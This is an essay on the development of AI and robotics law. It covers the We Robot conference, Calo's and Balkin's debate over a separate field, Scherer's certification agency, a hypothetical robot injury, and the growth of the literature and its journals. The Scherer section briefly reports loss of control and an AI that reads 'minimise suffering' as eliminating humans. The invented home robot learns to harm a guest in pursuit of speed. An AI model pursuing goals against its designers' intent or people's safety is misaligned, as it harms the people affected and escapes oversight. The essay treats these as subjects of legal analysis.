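The conference numbering explains the disagreement. Ticket Spot's *We Robot 2025 is happening at Windsor Law* calls the Windsor meeting the 13th annual conference, and the We Robot organisers called Berlin 2026 the 14th. There were twelve conferences from 2012 to 2023, so these numbers are correct only if the European meeting isn't counted. We Robot therefore held an extra event in Europe in 2024 but no annual conference.

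Turnover among the regulars has been low. Seven of the 25 members of the 2026 programme committee had been on the programme in 2012: Calo, Froomkin, Hartzog, Millar, Smart, Kate Darling and Katie Szilagyi. Richards returned as a discussant. Kristen Thomasen, who had spoken in 2012 about robots and interrogation, advised the organisers. One would expect this of a community, but it also means a fairly small group has had a lot of say over which papers get in.

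### The two volumes of *Robot Law*

Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited the conference's first book, *Robot Law*, and launched it at the 2016 meeting. Calo called it "a perfect snapshot of the early days of an exciting new field". Eight of its fourteen chapters match papers from the 2012 programme, and at least three more match papers from 2013. Sousa e Silva considered it a very important contribution to a field "still in its infancy", but noted that it was not the first of its kind. Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* came out in 2013, and a French book on robot law in 2015. Solum, whose 1992 essay was on legal personhood, recommended *Robot Law* on his blog.

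Thomasen replaced Kerr as an editor for the second volume of *Robot Law* (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen, 2025). Most of its authors had also contributed to We Robot, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law*.

The first volume ends with a part on war. In it, Kerr and Szilagyi call for an international agreement on killer robots without taking a firm view of what it should contain. Asaro goes further and argues for laws that would pre-empt autonomous weapons. He relies on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that protects people under the "laws of humanity" where no specific rule covers them. The second volume has four sections, and none is about war.

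The second volume also differs on robot rights. In the first, Darling considered whether some reasons for protecting animals might apply to social robots, since people become attached to them and abusing them might encourage cruelty elsewhere. The second opens with "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead", by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk. Other chapters cover things few people would call robots, such as platform algorithms that harm marginalised communities, or AI as an author.

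Martin Holohan (2025) says in *Robot Law*, his review of the second volume for the European Journal of Risk Regulation, that the first volume dealt with more foundational issues, while the second explores problems that arise once robots are part of society and can, in some respects, operate without overt human decisions. The second volume's sections run from the supposed neutrality of machines, through manipulation, to responsibility and individual rights, and Holohan finds that each tries to build on the one before. The tables of contents support the contrast, but the second book is a late record of the debate, since Elish's chapter on moral crumple zones had been a conference paper nine years earlier.

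The books also show that the discussant system can lead to collaboration. In 2012 Froomkin was the discussant for a paper by Millar and Kerr on when people should defer to expert robots. Froomkin and Kerr wrote a chapter for the second volume with the computer scientist Joelle Pineau on what happens to medicine when AI diagnoses better than doctors. In 2016 Margot Kaminski was the discussant for Helen Norton and Toni Massaro's paper on free speech rights for AI, and the three wrote the chapter on that subject together.

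### Two neighbouring meetings

Privacy scholars already had a meeting of this kind, the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC). It began in 2008, and Daniel Solove and Chris Hoofnagle organised it, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Law Scholars Conference, WPF commenter*. For years it alternated between Berkeley and George Washington University. PLSC's guide for newcomers describes almost the same procedure as We Robot's. Authors do not present, participants read the papers in advance, and a commentator summarises the argument in three to five minutes and then leads the discussion. We Robot's founders may well have borrowed the idea, given their background in privacy law.

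But PLSC is for testing unfinished work in private. Participants may not reveal who said what or share the drafts, and about ten sessions run at once. We Robot posts its papers and has streamed its sessions, so it could reach people who had never been invited to such a conference.

By 2026 We Robot and PLSC shared some people and subjects. Shira Gur-Arieh took a paper on how language models handle ambiguous legal language to We Robot in Berlin in April and to PLSC in Indiana in May. Hartzog and Paul Ohm were on both programmes. Ohm, Kaminski and Meg Jones also led a PLSC session called "Is AI Law Privacy Law?" (*2026 Privacy Law Scholars Conference*, 2026). They asked whether AI law was just data protection law that people had kept putting off, and whether PLSC needed a new name.

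The conference now called FAccT, short for fairness, accountability and transparency, grew out of a workshop for machine-learning researchers. It first met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. According to ACM FAccT's press release, the organisers expected over 450 people, and the law professor Deborah Hellman gave one of the two keynotes. Much of the research is technical. The prize-winning papers that year included a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when its designers make it fairer, and a case study of software that helps child protection staff decide which reports to investigate.

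Engineers came to We Robot, which lawyers had founded, and lawyers joined FAccT, which had grown out of computer science. Some of these lawyers soon helped to run FAccT. Calo and Sandra Wachter of Oxford chaired its law and policy track in 2019, according to ACM FAccT's committee list. Karen Levy, who co-wrote two chapters of the second *Robot Law* volume, chaired the empirical studies track with Sharad Goel. In 2026, Levy was also the commentator on Gur-Arieh's paper at PLSC. Frank Pasquale, Andrew Selbst and Katherine Strandburg, who had all been on FAccT's 2019 programme committee, took part in PLSC in 2026 as well.

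## What did the early works argue, and why did they say a separate field was needed?

People who meet at a yearly conference do not necessarily share a subject. Internet lawyers had faced this objection in 1996, at a Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the federal judge Easterbrook (1996) compared their specialty to a course on horses. Courts hear many cases about people who buy horses, treat sick ones or get kicked. A student who read all the cases on kicks would still not know tort law very well, because those cases apply general rules on injuries. Easterbrook thought that even a future horse trader should take the ordinary courses in property, torts and commercial law, with a few horse cases among the ones on "cucumbers, cats, coal, and cribs".

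He also doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to write rules for them. He expected his own knowledge to be out of date within five years, and pointed out that courts still disagreed about something as familiar as photocopying a journal article. He advised making property rights clear and letting people bargain. For instance, each computer file could carry its own terms for copying, and programs could agree on them and pay automatically.

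Lessig, a law professor who had heard the speech, recalled in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that it met an awkward silence and some polite applause. He accepted Easterbrook's condition that a special subject should illuminate the whole of the law, and he tried to meet it. He argued that law is only one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, prices and "architecture", which means the physical world or, online, the software. A shop assistant can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell them pornography, but a website in 1999 had no easy way to tell. A legislature could change the rule, or it could regulate people through code by pushing companies to build browsers that signal when the user is a minor.

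People may not notice that a limit in software is somebody's choice. AOL, an early internet provider, let only 23 people into a chat room, and users could easily mistake the number somebody had picked for a technical limit. Lessig compared this with a federal rule that stopped doctors in government-funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion. A patient could mistake the government's policy for her own doctor's advice. This example works as a reply to Easterbrook because it doesn't involve computers, and so shows that thinking about software had turned up a problem that exists elsewhere in law. Lessig also worried that copy protection could block copying that copyright law permits, and Easterbrook's self-enforcing files would carry the same risk.

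The reply shows that studying a specialised subject can teach something general, but not that this is true of every new technology. Anyone who wanted a law of robots therefore still had to make that case for robots.

### Calo's three qualities

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, made the fullest case for a separate field. He identifies the "essential qualities" that distinguish a technology from its predecessors and its component parts, then asks which legal assumptions they upset. For the internet, he names connection, collaboration and control. Connection, for example, upset the rules on where people can sue. A Pennsylvania court had to decide whether a Californian company could be sued there because people in Pennsylvania could use its website.

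Calo defines a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but doesn't act on the world. A remote-controlled car acts, but a person does the thinking. These are matters of degree, and Calo allows that some software might count as a robot. For example, he imagines a room with a projected figure that talks to visitors and has a line of credit to order them takeaway food.

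Calo left conscious machines out because he thought ordinary commercial robots would cause enough legal trouble. An AI might announce that it is self-aware, and nobody could refute it. It might cite a Supreme Court case on the right to have children to claim a right to copy itself, and the copies might then want to vote. If the law granted both rights, the copies could outnumber all other voters, so it would have to refuse one. Calo thought problems like this were of a different order, and that scholars who picked out one manageable question about human-level AI were cheating.

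The first essential quality of robots that Calo identifies is embodiment. A writer who loses a manuscript when a word processor freezes does not usually think of suing Microsoft. Early on, American courts limited liability for lost data, partly through the economic loss doctrine, which restricts tort claims for purely financial harm. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post. These protections helped people build freely on one another's software. They fit badly when a robot breaks somebody's arm while running a third-party app, because the economic loss doctrine does not limit claims for physical injury, and the free speech arguments for protecting websites hardly apply to a moving machine. Yet Calo thinks robotics needs the same openness to outside developers.

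Embodiment can also leave victims with too little legal protection. Calo takes an example from Nora Engstrom's work on 3D printing, in which a company sells a design that customers print at home. If a printed toothbrush cuts someone's gums, the victim would want to sue under strict liability, which makes commercial sellers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. But the law generally counts only tangible things as products. A court once refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after the book misidentified poisonous mushrooms, and a design file might be more like the encyclopedia than the toothbrush.

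Calo's second quality is emergence, by which he means useful behaviour that nobody predicted. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine has decided something. An emergent system may be no more deliberate than ants, which produce complicated behaviour by following simple rules. This creates a legal problem because criminal liability depends on what a defendant intended or knew, and tort liability depends on what a defendant should have foreseen. If engineers build a machine in order to be surprised by it, the machine can harm someone without anyone fitting the usual description of a wrongdoer.

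Emergence also makes it harder to apply legal rules that depend on control. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim need not prove exactly what the owner did wrong, since barrels don't normally do that unless someone was careless. But the victim must show that the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. If several robots help to diagnose and treat a hospital patient who then wakes up injured, the manufacturer, the programmers and the hospital may each have controlled part of what happened, and perhaps none of them controlled all of it.

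The third quality is social valence, the tendency of people to react to robots as if they were social beings. One soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. American tort law may compensate someone hurt while rescuing a person, but not someone hurt while rescuing a possession, even a pet. That rule treats attachment to objects as a personal quirk, which becomes harder to defend if most people form such attachments and designers encourage them. A household robot might also harm privacy without recording anything, by making people feel watched. Calo expects the law to need a new category between person and object.

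Calo was less impressed by earlier attempts to treat software as an agent. Chopra and White had proposed treating programs as if they had intentions. He objected that this sometimes serves the law's aims and sometimes defeats them, and that their book offers no way to tell which it will do. He preferred Solum's more modest 1992 approach.

### Why Calo wanted a separate field

Easterbrook could still be right even if all this is true, since tort lawyers might deal with the barrels and criminal lawyers with the intentions. Calo therefore proposes that a technology deserves separate study if it requires systematic change in law or legal institutions to preserve or replace the earlier balance of values. A few new statutes are not enough, because dozens of American states already had laws on robots. The technology does not have to be beyond the reach of existing law, as some early internet scholars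 had believed cyberspace was. Railways pass this test because they arguably led courts to adopt negligence as a general standard of liability, and radio passes because it led the United States to set up a new agency.

He suggests three possible changes to law and institutions for robots. Legislatures might make it a minor offence to deploy a machine that could physically cause a certain harm, if that harm then happens. Tort law might rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk, as environmental and financial regulation already do. The federal government might also set up a robotics commission.

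Calo's case for a separate field depends on the same assumption failing in several areas of law at once. If foreseeability breaks down in tort, then intent probably breaks down in criminal law, and so does the test for defamation when a program writes the statement. Scholars who study these problems together may find a solution in one area that helps in another. Calo wanted robotics law to take three things from cyberlaw: Lessig's insight about code, a close interest in analogies, and the habit of working with engineers.

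This answers Easterbrook better than a list of interesting cases would, though it rests on predictions. Calo also had an interest in the conclusion, because he had helped found We Robot.

### Balkin's objection

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its method. He thinks technologies have no essential qualities that lawyers can safely rely on, because people keep changing how they use technology. Thirty years earlier, someone might have said the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet's essential features might have seemed to be anonymity and the ease of crossing borders. By 1999 people worried about filtering and surveillance, and a few years later they were excited about volunteers producing encyclopedias and software together. In Balkin's view, Calo could name three neat qualities of the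 internet only because he was looking back over two decades.

Balkin prefers to ask what a technology brings to the foreground of social life, and why lawyers care. He agrees, for example, that physical injury matters, but says it stands out because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of digital harm. Embodiment therefore matters as much because of existing law as because of the robots themselves. A trading program can destabilise a market without touching anyone, so he refuses to draw a sharp line between robots and other AI systems, and expects the line to blur.

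Balkin keeps Calo's idea of emergence but gives it more causes. Calo attributes it mainly to complex programs that learn, and Balkin adds that many people contribute to a robot. One company makes the hardware, another makes the operating system, and outside developers write the apps. The robot also receives software updates and data from other robots, and a hacker may interfere with any of it. Even if the robot learned nothing, it could be very hard to say whose contribution caused an accident. Balkin worries that people will fail to control code, a different problem from the control of people through code that Lessig had described.

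He also expects people to argue opportunistically. A company whose program writes a novel will claim the novel as its own work, but if the program defames somebody, the same company will stress that nobody could have predicted it. This warning may be the most useful practical one in any of these works, and it doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds.

Balkin proposes the "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People accept a robot as a substitute for a living thing for certain purposes, and stop when it suits them, much as they use margarine in place of butter. They seldom mistake the robot for a living thing. The substitution can be emotional, as when an owner feels betrayed by a companion robot that sends personal data to a company. It can also be calculated. For example, a government may send robots to war because soldiers' deaths reduce its public support, and an employer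 may like workers who cannot join a union. Calo's examples are mostly about how people feel towards the machine, whereas Balkin's draw attention to whoever deployed it.

The two agree that the law should for now divide rights and duties among humans, but their disagreement over the essential features of robots affects the case for a separate field. If the important features of robots keep changing, the scope of robotics law will have to change too, and a field defined by machines with bodies could end up studying the wrong thing.

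### The danger of a human-like robot

Richards and Smart had raised a different worry at the first We Robot conference. They thought lawyers would understand robots through metaphors, as they had understood earlier technologies, and that a bad metaphor would be hard to undo. Their example was wiretapping, which American courts at first did not count as a search if police tapped the telephone line without entering the building. The courts took decades to change their minds.

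They define a robot as a constructed system that shows physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. They most wanted to avoid the metaphor behind the android fallacy. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2014, explained that the more human a robot seems, the more readily people will credit it with free will and the less they will hold its designers responsible. He wrote that the paper contained almost no legal analysis and thought this was its strength, because it made lawyers pause before they chose a comparison.

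In Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart gave a technical explanation for why the mistake is tempting. He said a robot's sensors pick up differences that people miss. If the temperature changes by half a degree, the robot may respond differently, which looks like a whim to a person in the room. Smart preferred to think of even a sophisticated robot as "a really, really fancy hammer".

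That seems to conflict only partly with Calo's claim that robots belong somewhere between people and objects. A court could accept that a soldier was attached to a robot, and that the attachment was predictable, without believing that the robot was a comrade. The two views do conflict when the law assigns blame. Calo writes in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, however, that judges who use the robot as a metaphor tend to picture a machine with no discretion. Judges may therefore risk two opposite mistakes, one about robots that look human and one about robots in general.

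### Scherer on regulating AI

Calo, Balkin, Richards and Smart wrote mainly about how courts and scholars should think. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer, a practising attorney, asked what a government could do. He found little legal scholarship on regulating AI, though he thought work on robots was somewhat further along.

The first difficulty is defining AI. If the law defines it as a machine that pursues goals, a stamping machine may qualify, because it works towards the goal of stamping. A definition based on acting rationally would cover harmless chess programs but not dangerous systems that behave irrationally. Scherer settled for machines that do things which would require intelligence in a human, a definition he admitted was circular.

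Regulating AI before it causes harm is difficult for four reasons. Unlike nuclear reactors, which are hard to hide, AI research needs little visible infrastructure, so a regulator may not know about it. The people who work on one system may live in different countries. They may have designed its parts separately, with no plan to combine them. And an outsider inspecting the finished system may be unable to find the dangerous feature.

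Acting after harm has occurred also has problems. Scherer describes C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Designers want unexpected findings like this. But if a system keeps learning after it is sold, its maker could argue that those later experiences were a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. If courts agreed, victims might have nobody to sue.

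In IEET's *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, John Danaher sorted Scherer's case into arguments about definition, acting beforehand and acting afterwards, and counted eight separate problems.

One of them, loss of control, is close to the concerns of alignment researchers. The person responsible for a system might lose control of it while someone else could still stop it, or everyone might lose control. Scherer repeats a textbook example of an AI that is told to minimise human suffering and concludes that the surest way is to have no humans. Such a system might understand what its designers meant but be indifferent to it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research, and thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who had run that institute, for comments on a draft. The two fields therefore had some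 contact in 2016. But Calo, whose article did more to define robotics law, had deliberately left out machines of this kind.

Scherer proposed a new agency to certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited tort liability, while those responsible for uncertified systems would face strict liability. This would give companies a reason to submit to inspection while keeping uncertified systems legal. The legislature would set the aims, the agency would work out the rules, and courts would divide responsibility after an accident. The proposal depends on there being a company to sue, which Scherer thought likely because large corporations already did much of the work. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe, because the threat of damages is little deterrent if no one would survive to claim them.

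### A home robot injures a guest

An invented case shows how much these ideas add. A family buys a robot that tidies the house and learns from experience. Over several months, it learns that it can tidy fastest by putting away each dining chair the moment someone gets up. At a dinner party, a guest half rises to pass a dish, the robot takes the chair, and the guest falls and breaks a wrist. Nobody programmed the robot to do this, and the family had never seen it happen.

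Under ordinary American product liability law, the guest has a decent claim against the manufacturer. The guest would argue that the design was defective because the robot could move furniture with a person in reach, and that a simple safeguard would have prevented the injury. It hardly matters how the robot learned to do this. The manufacturer might reply that software is not a product, but the robot is tangible, and Calo himself notes that courts have allowed claims when faulty software caused physical injury. A negligence claim against the family looks weaker because they had no warning.

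Calo focuses on foreseeability, which he says matters even under strict liability. If a robot takes a chair from under a guest, the maker will say that no one could have predicted it, while the guest will say that anyone could have predicted that a furniture-moving robot would move furniture at the wrong moment. Both descriptions are accurate, and the outcome may depend on which one the court adopts. Calo would also ask whether the robot had done it before, because the law treats a dog's owner more harshly after the first bite. His idea of emergence explains why such arguments will keep coming up, but not which description a court should adopt.

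Balkin's argument matters more when the facts are more complicated. Suppose the robot picked up the habit from a tidying app that a third company wrote, or from an update based on robots in other homes. The guest then has several possible defendants, each able to blame the others. A judge who had read Balkin would also be suspicious if the maker had advertised how cleverly the robot learned and then told the court that the learning was somebody else's doing. The substitution effect suggests another route. If the family had hired a waiter who carelessly took the chair away, the waiter's employer would normally be liable even if the employer had done nothing wrong. A court could treat the robot as a waiter for this one purpose and make the family pay. Richards and Smart's warning applies here too, because the manufacturer could use the same fiction as an excuse.

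Under Scherer's scheme, the guest could rely on strict liability if the robot had no certificate, but would face limits on the claim if it had one.

The new field adds little to the simple version of the accident. A good tort lawyer would already think of the safeguard, the earlier incidents and the argument about foreseeability, and even the dispute among suppliers resembles old cases about car parts. The field is more useful for comparing cases across areas of law, because a prosecutor or a copyright lawyer may soon hear the same excuse that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. That benefit is real but smaller than Calo's talk of systematic change suggests, and Easterbrook could fairly cite the broken wrist case in support of his view.

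### What language models did to the theory

Language models are a harder test because they have only two of Calo's three qualities. They do useful things their makers did not predict, and people respond to them socially, but they have no bodies. Calo's working definition excludes technology that merely provides information, so it would leave out an ordinary chatbot. An AI agent that buys things on a user's behalf is closer to the room with a line of credit that Calo imagines.

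Balkin's position held up better. He had refused to separate robots from AI, and he pointed out that people may see robots as alive because they move, and AI systems as alive because they speak. He added that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. His example was the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system.

Calo had also described himself as conservative about the technology. He saw little reason to expect AI to approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He underestimated the pace of progress, at least for software, and acknowledged at the end of the article that he might have.

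Embodiment is still relevant. The EU's new product liability rules cover injuries by AI agents but not lost money, a distinction close to the one Calo described in American law. Balkin would also expect this, because the distinction comes from the law and now applies to a technology with no body.

Calo's forecast about risk management has held up well, but his reasons explain only part of the change. Kaminski (2023) writes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and the EU turned to risk regulation, and that the known harms of AI arguably challenge the traditional liability model. Calo expected unpredictable machines that could physically hurt people to drive the change. But the AI Act also covers software that ranks job applicants, which cannot physically hurt anyone and may do its damage quite predictably.

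It is more doubtful that the field then dealt with AI as a whole. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) complained that legal scholarship had offered little on regulating AI as a technology, as opposed to its particular uses, and that computer scientists and technologists dominated the discussion. Scherer had made much the same complaint eight years earlier. Calo's method may be part of the reason, since it starts from the legal doctrines a machine upsets and so tends to lead scholars to study one doctrine at a time.

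Calo himself moved towards a broader subject with his 2025 book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, which is about how lawyers should analyse technology in general. If one method can work for robots, language models and later technologies, there is less need for a separate law of robots and a better case for a field of law and technology. Such a method would also partly meet Easterbrook's demand for general principles.

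## How large did the field become, and who paid for it?

Legal writing about AI grew rapidly soon after Calo and Balkin argued over what made robots new. The best evidence is a collection of 3,931 HeinOnline articles from 1960 to 2018 that Goanta and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists at Maastricht University, compiled. The articles came from 1,113 of the more than 2,700 law journals that HeinOnline indexes, so about two in five had carried at least one article that mentioned AI. Those journals averaged only three or four such articles each over the period.

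The field grew fastest at the end. Rosca and colleagues, from the same group, say that over 2,500 of these publications existed by 2015, which leaves at most about 1,430 for 2016 to 2018, or some 477 a year. Lawyers wrote little about AI before about 1986, so a fairer estimate of the earlier rate assumes that all 2,500 appeared in the 30 years from 1986. That gives 83 a year, and an increase of a little under sixfold. Spreading them evenly over the 56 years from 1960 would give about 45 a year and a misleading increase of more than tenfold.

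Academics in other fields were also turning to AI. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 137 million peer-reviewed publications for 214 AI-related phrases. The share that matched stayed below 1 percent until 1995, had reached 3 percent by 2017, and then rose to 5.3 percent over the five years from 2017 to 2021. More than half of all AI publications since 1960 came out in those five years. Dentistry's AI share almost doubled between 2020 and 2021, one of the biggest jumps.

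The comparison with law is loose, because a dentist in this count may have used AI only to analyse images, while most lawyers were writing about AI. Still, it suggests that law's surge owed a good deal to the general boom in AI, and much of it would probably have happened without We Robot or Calo's argument for a separate field.

### What one mention proves

The Maastricht group counted an article if it contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" even once, so a tax article with a single footnote about AI counts as much as a book-length study of robot liability. An article that mentions only "robots" or "algorithms" doesn't count. The group acknowledged that other keywords might have produced a different collection.

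A later study shows how many irrelevant articles a keyword search can bring in. For *The state of AI and intellectual property*, Lendvai, Mezei and Pogacsas (2026) searched the database Scopus for articles that combined a term for AI with a term for intellectual property. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, where a match should mean more than a mention in a footnote. After reading the abstracts, they kept about 264 articles and rejected 446, or roughly five out of eight, as irrelevant. Some were engineering papers on watermarking with no legal analysis, and others mentioned a patented dataset in passing. The Maastricht search may have done better, because this one used loose terms such as "licensing" and "open access" and Scopus covers far more than law, but nobody read all 3,931 articles to check.

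### How a program sorted the articles

The Maastricht group instead used a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words they tend to share. It counts how often each word appears in each article, regardless of grammar or word order. Each topic is a list of weighted words that tend to appear in the same articles. One list might have "weapon", "military" and "war" near the top, and another might have "liability", "driver" and "manufacturer".

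The method treats articles as if their authors had drawn words at random from a few such lists. The program looks for the lists most likely to have produced the articles and estimates how much each article drew on each list. An article about driverless army trucks might come out as half weapons and half car accidents. The program has no information about what the words mean, so people have to name the topics afterwards.

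People also have to choose the number of topics. Rosca and colleagues tried every multiple of five from 5 to 100 and found that two statistical measures of quality levelled off at around 35 or 40. Two legal researchers then compared versions with 30, 35, 40 and 45 topics and judged that 35 made the most sense. Three researchers labelled each topic from its 20 leading words and checked the labels against article titles. They could make sense of 32 of the 35 topics. One of the other three consisted largely of fragments of web addresses, such as "https", "www" and "pdf".

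The 32 topics range from copyright, privacy and health to tax and legal education. The researchers judged that only 18 related to AI or to digital technology more generally. One article can draw on several topics, and the topics differ in size, so this doesn't mean that nearly half the articles were irrelevant. But the researchers suspected that some articles on public policy or competition merely mentioned AI, and they left out the other 14 topics when they traced changes over time.

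### From expert systems to driverless cars

To see how interests changed, the group counted each article's three strongest topics by year. It left out lower-ranked topics because a sample had shown that they were little help in understanding an article.

During the first boom in AI research, 45 percent of the articles dealt with trends in legal technology, 21 percent with information retrieval, and 13 percent with knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply coded rules to the facts of a case, as Anne Gardner's did. These shares come from very few articles, possibly 38, judging by the exact percentages, and the group warned against giving the early figures much weight.

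Knowledge-based systems and legal technology had declined the most as topics by the era of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Privacy, autonomous vehicles, military technology, financial regulation, algorithmic decision-making and the regulation of innovation had all grown. Privacy first appeared as a topic during an early slump in AI research, hardly changed for decades, and then rose suddenly.

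Computational law's share of the literature therefore fell as the share on the law that governs AI rose. This supports the impression Goanta and colleagues formed from a preliminary reading. The sixfold rise also understates the growth of AI and robotics law, because computational law made up much of the earlier total. Lawyers didn't necessarily stop writing about expert systems, since interest in most topics grew in absolute terms.

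Perhaps the most revealing number is the smallest one. Only about 28 authors had written more than five of the articles. That is far fewer than the 100 to 600 authors of a typical specialty, and some of the 28 must have been computational lawyers. By 2018 the literature on law and AI was large, but few people had made a career of it. Most authors seem to have written about AI once or twice and carried on with their usual subjects, much as the essayists of the 1980s had done. (The group also looked for articles that repeated earlier ones, and found some that probably did.)

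### Counts after 2018

Later researchers used other databases and narrower searches, so their figures can't simply extend the Maastricht series. Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica (2026), in *AI spring and its regulation discourse*, looked for papers on regulation and public governance. Alawamleh (2025), in *Future-Oriented Civil and Private Law*, was interested in private law, and Prama, Shukla and Bajpai, in *The Codification Of Code*, in AI and law generally. Their totals have little in common:

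| Study | What the authors looked for | Period | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosca and colleagues | Any mention of "artificial intelligence" in HeinOnline | 1960–2018 | 3,931 |
| Lendvai and colleagues | AI and intellectual property law | 2013–2023 | about 264 |
| Debelak and colleagues | AI regulation and public governance | 2018–2025 | 209 |
| Alawamleh | AI and private law, including legal technology | 2017–2023 | 279 |
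| Prama and colleagues | AI and law, including expert systems and crime prediction | not stated | over 11,000 |

Debelak and colleagues set no starting date for their search but found nothing from before 2018, although HeinOnline held thousands of articles that mentioned AI by then. This is because a paper had to match four groups of terms at once: AI, terms such as accountability or liability, terms such as public administration or governance, and an institution or body of law such as the OECD, the European Union or international law. Debelak and colleagues accept that this favours European and other Western work.

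Within those limits, the number of papers grew steeply. They found 9 papers from 2020, 18 from 2021, 26 from 2023, and more than 130 from 2024 and 2025 together, over 60 percent of the total. They connect the rise with milestones such as the AI Act, which is plausible given that their search terms included the Act. Research on intellectual property grew similarly a little earlier. Lendvai and colleagues found between one and three articles a year until 2017, then nine in 2018 and 100 in 2023.

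The other two studies are much less useful. Alawamleh describes a surge of interest but also gives an annual growth rate of minus 18 percent, and much of the literature in that study is about computational law. The largest count, of 11,000 publications, also mixes work on the law that governs AI with work on programs that lawyers and police forces might use. None of these studies gives the number of articles on AI and robotics law published in 2025, but they all report that growth continued well after the Maastricht figures end.

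Many American law reviews receive articles through the submission platform Scholastica, which publishes the most common keywords on the articles they accept. "Artificial intelligence" has been among the top 25 every year since Scholastica began tracking them in 2021. In 2025 it ranked tenth, one place above "supreme court" and ten above "privacy". Keywords are a better measure than passing mentions because they describe what an article is about, but this one also covers articles on lawyers' own use of AI. The subjects of the articles Scholastica highlights have also changed, from whether AI can be trusted (2021) to ethics and privacy, then intellectual property, and more recently corporate governance.

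Demand from readers had also grown. HeinOnline reported that "artificial intelligence" was its users' most searched phrase in 2023.

From about 2025, article counts have a new weakness, because language models can help write the articles. The essay *The Coming Law Review Shortage* predicts that law reviews will receive thousands of additional submissions. If that happens, a rise in the number of articles on AI law could reflect easier writing as well as greater interest. Leading journals showed little sign of AI-written text in 2025. According to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026), Julian Nyarko ran 273 articles from top law reviews through an AI-text detector, which flagged nine. The estimated share of AI-written words exceeded 5 percent in only five of those. Top law reviews reject most of what they receive, though, so the submissions may look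 quite different.

### Journals for the law of AI

For most of this period, scholars of AI and robotics law had no specialist journal to write for. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* covered computational law. The first sign of a separate outlet came around January 2017, when the Social Science Research Network, where legal scholars post drafts, began an eJournal called "Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, & Ethics". It was an alert service for papers already on the network. Slaw's *New AI and Law eJournal on Legal Scholarship Network* explains that anyone could subscribe for free. Practice Source's *SLAW Report* lists one of its early items, a law student's paper on how to educate lawmakers about self-driving cars and test the vehicles.

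A journal in the usual sense followed a year later, when the legal research company Fastcase (2018) launched *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, or RAIL, in January 2018. It published six issues a year under Fastcase's new imprint, Full Court Press. ABA Journal's *A Fastcase original* describes its contents as articles in the style of a law review, along with commentary from experts in legal technology. RAIL was aimed at practising lawyers. A year's subscription cost $495 in 2019, and the board of editors consisted of nine lawyers at law firms and Fastcase's chief executive. A young academic hoping for tenure would have had little reason to publish there.

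The University of Arizona had meanwhile started the *Arizona Law Journal of Emerging Technologies*, which is more academic but less specialised, covering new technology in general. The journal dates from 2015 and published its first issue in May 2017, according to Arizona Law's *Journal of Emerging Technologies Publishes Inaugural Issue* (2017). Unlike most American law school journals, it uses peer review. Its faculty adviser, Derek Bambauer, wanted short articles that would connect lawyers with researchers in other disciplines.

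Europe got a specialist journal, the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* (AIRe), in March 2024. University of Luxembourg's *Introducing AIRe first issue* (2024) names Mark Cole, a law professor there, as a co-founder. Lexxion publishes the journal four times a year. It carries articles, notes on important court judgments, and reports on new rules from correspondents in 19 countries and regions, including Argentina and Vietnam. It invites articles on subjects including tort, copyright, criminal law and discrimination, so its scope is much the same as that of AI and robotics law as a whole. The twelve members of the editorial board are mostly academics, but include an official of the European Commission. Lexxion's *AIRe*, in its information for advertisers, lists a print run of 500, which is small even for a journal that also appears online.

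Cambridge University Press followed with *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, a free-to-read journal whose first volume is dated 2025. According to the publisher's *Inspiring crossdisciplinary conversations*, the editors are Rumman Chowdhury, Megan Ma and Martin Ebers, and the journal will cover topics from regulation to responsible practice in language that policymakers can follow. One of its early collections, *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Large Language Models* (2025), starts with a position paper on how language models work and includes an article on American privacy norms. Engineers at We Robot had likewise spent years explaining sensors to lawyers.

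The field therefore meets the test of having its own journals, but it did so late, and the journals may not matter very much. Specialist journals are most valuable to scholars whom general editors turn away, and American law reviews were accepting plenty of articles on AI by 2021. An author who can publish in the *Cornell Law Review* has good career reasons to do so. General journals have also devoted whole issues to AI. WashU Law's *Dean Stefanie Lindquist and Journal of Law & Policy Release New Volume* announces one on AI in research and policymaking, from a journal founded in 1968. In the introduction, Lindquist calls AI "a consuming preoccupation for law students, lawyers, and judges". Much of that volume, however, is about how AI changes legal work, which is a different subject from the law that governs AI.

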